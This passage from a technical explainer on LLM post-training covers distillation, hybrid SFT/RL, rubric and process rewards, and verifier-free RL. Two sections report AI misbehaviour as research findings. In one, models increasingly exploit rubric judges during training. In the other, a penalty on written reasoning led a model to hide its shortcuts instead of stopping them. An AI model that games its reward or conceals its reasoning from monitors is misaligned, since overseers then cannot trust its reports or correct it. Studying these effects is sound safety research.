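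The researchers classed a test as outside the training range if at least one specialist's score had dropped noticeably on it, so the teachers' decline is partly a result of the grouping. A further experiment with Qwen3-32B as the teacher is more convincing. Qwen3-32B outscored the student on most tests, yet students that learned from it still ended 3.0 points below their starting level on the three competitions. Combining a more capable teacher with broader training problems removed the loss.

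Skills learned separately also didn't always combine. A student model trained with one teacher for code and another for long documents improved on tests of each skill, but scored about the same as before on coding tasks with long inputs.

### The model as its own teacher

An earlier version of a model can serve as a teacher to restore skills that later training damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

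SFT on a model's own responses isn't a safe substitute for on-policy distillation. The lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers to a set of prompts, which in theory should leave the model unchanged, but its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution by chance, so training on it shifts the model, and the stored answers become off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new responses while the teacher stays fixed, so training moves the student back toward the teacher when it drifts.

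*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as an anchor while the student learns from six specialists that handle images as well as text. The student recovered 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The recipe also focuses on questions that the specialists solve but the student doesn't, so the result doesn't show how much the anchor contributed.

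In another variant, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. For example, a copy given the worked solution to the baker's problem could grade a copy without it. The new information then comes from whoever wrote the solution.

None of this restores variety. If a teacher uses two solutions equally often and the student always gives the first, the divergence in the formula above is only log 2, or 0.69. The divergence in the opposite direction, which corresponds to SFT on the teacher's responses, would be infinite. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that the usual objective makes responses less diverse and that its signal becomes unstable where the teacher is uncertain.

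### Demonstrations for the problems that RL can't start

Hybrid Post-Training, which Lv and colleagues based on their unified gradient, chooses between SFT and RL separately for each problem. The model writes eight rollouts, and the verifier computes the share that pass, P. The loss is then

$$L=\begin{cases}L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P>\gamma\\ L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P\le\gamma\end{cases}$$

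where the SFT loss uses a stored solution to the same problem. For Qwen models the threshold γ is 0, so the demonstration comes in only when all eight rollouts fail, which is when GRPO would have no gradient. For Llama, which started from a much lower level, the threshold is 2 passes in 8.

The share of SFT data falls automatically as the model improves, because there are fewer problems on which all eight rollouts fail. In a replication by Yan and colleagues, it had fallen to 2% by the end of training.

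The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LUFFY is an earlier method that adds demonstrations to GRPO's groups of rollouts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 4.7% | 19.3% |
| SFT | 25.1% | 22.8% | 44.5% |
| GRPO | 19.4% | 13.8% | 43.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 25.7% | 21.6% | 46.5% |
| LUFFY | 26.1% | 21.8% | 49.8% |
| Hybrid Post-Training | 33.0% | 21.9% | 52.7% |

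On AIME 2024, Hybrid Post-Training beat LUFFY, the strongest baseline on average, by 7 points, or about two of the test's 30 problems. Oat-Zero, another team's model trained with RL alone, had already scored a reported 33.4% on the same test, though its average was only 43.8%. On AIME 2025, SFT alone did slightly better than the hybrid. The 2.9-point lead in the average is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit.

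The pass@1024 result is more direct evidence about exploration. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, a slightly easier competition, the hybrid had the highest pass@1024 overall, and the methods that included SFT did better than GRPO alone. Lv and colleagues had thought a mixture of SFT and GRPO might score between the two. On MATH-500, the hybrid solved 58 problems that the GRPO model missed, and missed 15 that the GRPO model solved. The model seems to have learned solutions from the demonstrations that it wasn't finding by itself.

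The method needs a solution for any problem the model might fail, and solutions are expensive if people have to write them. Yan and colleagues therefore allowed each method only 128 demonstrations when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Hybrid Post-Training then averaged 38.8% on six maths tests and plain RL 39.8%, a difference small enough to be noise. After the researchers raised its learning rate, plain RL also did better than earlier papers had reported, so poor tuning may explain part of the hybrid's original lead.

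The researchers' own method, FEST, uses all three signals at once. It runs GRPO on problems that have only a reference answer. On the 128 problems with demonstrations, it runs a form of DPO that trains the model to favor the demonstration over its latest rollout. The two versions of FEST averaged 42.0% and 42.4%. When the researchers instead combined RL with SFT on the same 128 demonstrations, giving SFT a weight that shrank during training, the average was 39.9%, no better than RL alone. A small set of demonstrations apparently helps more when training contrasts them with the model's own attempts.

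### Grading what the verifier ignores

A rubric reward replaces the single verdict with a list of criteria. A person or a model writes the list, and a language model grades the response on each item. The reward is a weighted sum of the grades.

In the baker's example, suppose the rubric gives half the reward for the right answer and half for correct working. A, the clear solution, now earns 1, and B, whose two errors cancel, earns 0.5. The average reward is 0.20, so the pushes on their scores are

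$$0.10\times(1-0.20)=0.08 \quad\text{for A},\qquad 0.20\times(0.5-0.20)=0.06\quad\text{for B}$$

The rubric helps only to the extent that the judge can spot the errors. With the plain verifier, the push on B was twice the push on A. If the judge misses B's errors half the time, B earns 0.75 on average and still gets the larger push, 0.10 compared with 0.075 for A.

Process scores measure the quality of the reasoning instead of the answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, combined scores for the model's confidence, the relevance of its reasoning to the question and the answer, and the coherence of that reasoning. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and ran DPO with an added SFT term. This required no reference answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 8.8 points on MATH500 and 7.1 on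 a test of predicting what code does. Choosing pairs by whether the answer was correct produced smaller gains.

Most of the new information seems to come from the coherence score, which has 70% of the weight and is the output of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When the researchers used the scores to pick one of Llama's responses, coherence alone led to a correct answer 78.55% of the time and all three scores together 78.57%, compared with 67.17% for a random pick. The gains are also in final-answer accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the reasoning improved.

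Any such judge can be exploited. Language models acting as verifiers can accept many wrong answers. Even a judge that applies its criteria faithfully can reward the wrong thing if the criteria are flawed, as the rubrics that stressed empathy and social harmony were. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models exploited their rubrics more as training went on. Zhang also cites a study that found that sampling several responses and keeping the one the judge scores highest can inflate scores without any training.

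### Reference answers without a verifier

Many questions in law, medicine or chemistry have a known answer that a program can't reliably recognise in other words. VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose, avoids the comparison. The model writes its reasoning, z, and the software then inserts the reference answer, y*, in place of the model's own. The reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer:

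$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

If only one wording of the answer is correct, this equals the expected reward from an exact-match verifier, but with less noise, because the method doesn't have to sample an answer. The method can also penalise some faulty reasoning. After "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 30 =", a competent model gives "18" a low probability, so B gets little reward. But a model that has memorised the answer may give it a high probability whatever reasoning comes before it.

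Training Qwen3-8B-Base with VeriFree raised its MMLU-Pro score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% after RL with a language model as verifier. The two methods performed equally well on the 1.7B model.

The method still needs reference answers, even though it removes the verifier. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions with reference answers, keeping only answers shorter than seven tokens. A good explanation of opportunity cost has no such reference because many different texts would work, and the probability of any one of them is a poor guide to the quality of another.

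### Penalties on written reasoning

Grading the reasoning can also make it less honest. Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

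A model can avoid a penalty on the text either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the penalty treats both the same. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Rewards for coherent or relevant reasoning carry a similar risk, because they favour text that looks good to the scorer, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

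### Which gaps narrow and which move

The evidence that mixed or richer signals help is strongest for the model's own mistakes, at least on tasks close to the training problems and with a compatible teacher. These signals also reduce the problem of failed exploration when someone can supply a solution. For qualities that previously went unchecked, the difficulty is now mostly in designing the rubric and relying on the judge, whose errors are harder to find than those of a short program.

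The problem of handling disagreement between people has also moved, in this case to the training of specialist models. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists include one for human preference and others for safety and for declining to answer. A student trained on them copies whatever balance each one learned, and the teacher's token scores don't record who would have objected. Online DPO has the same limit because, although it collects new judgements throughout training, each one is still a choice between two answers.
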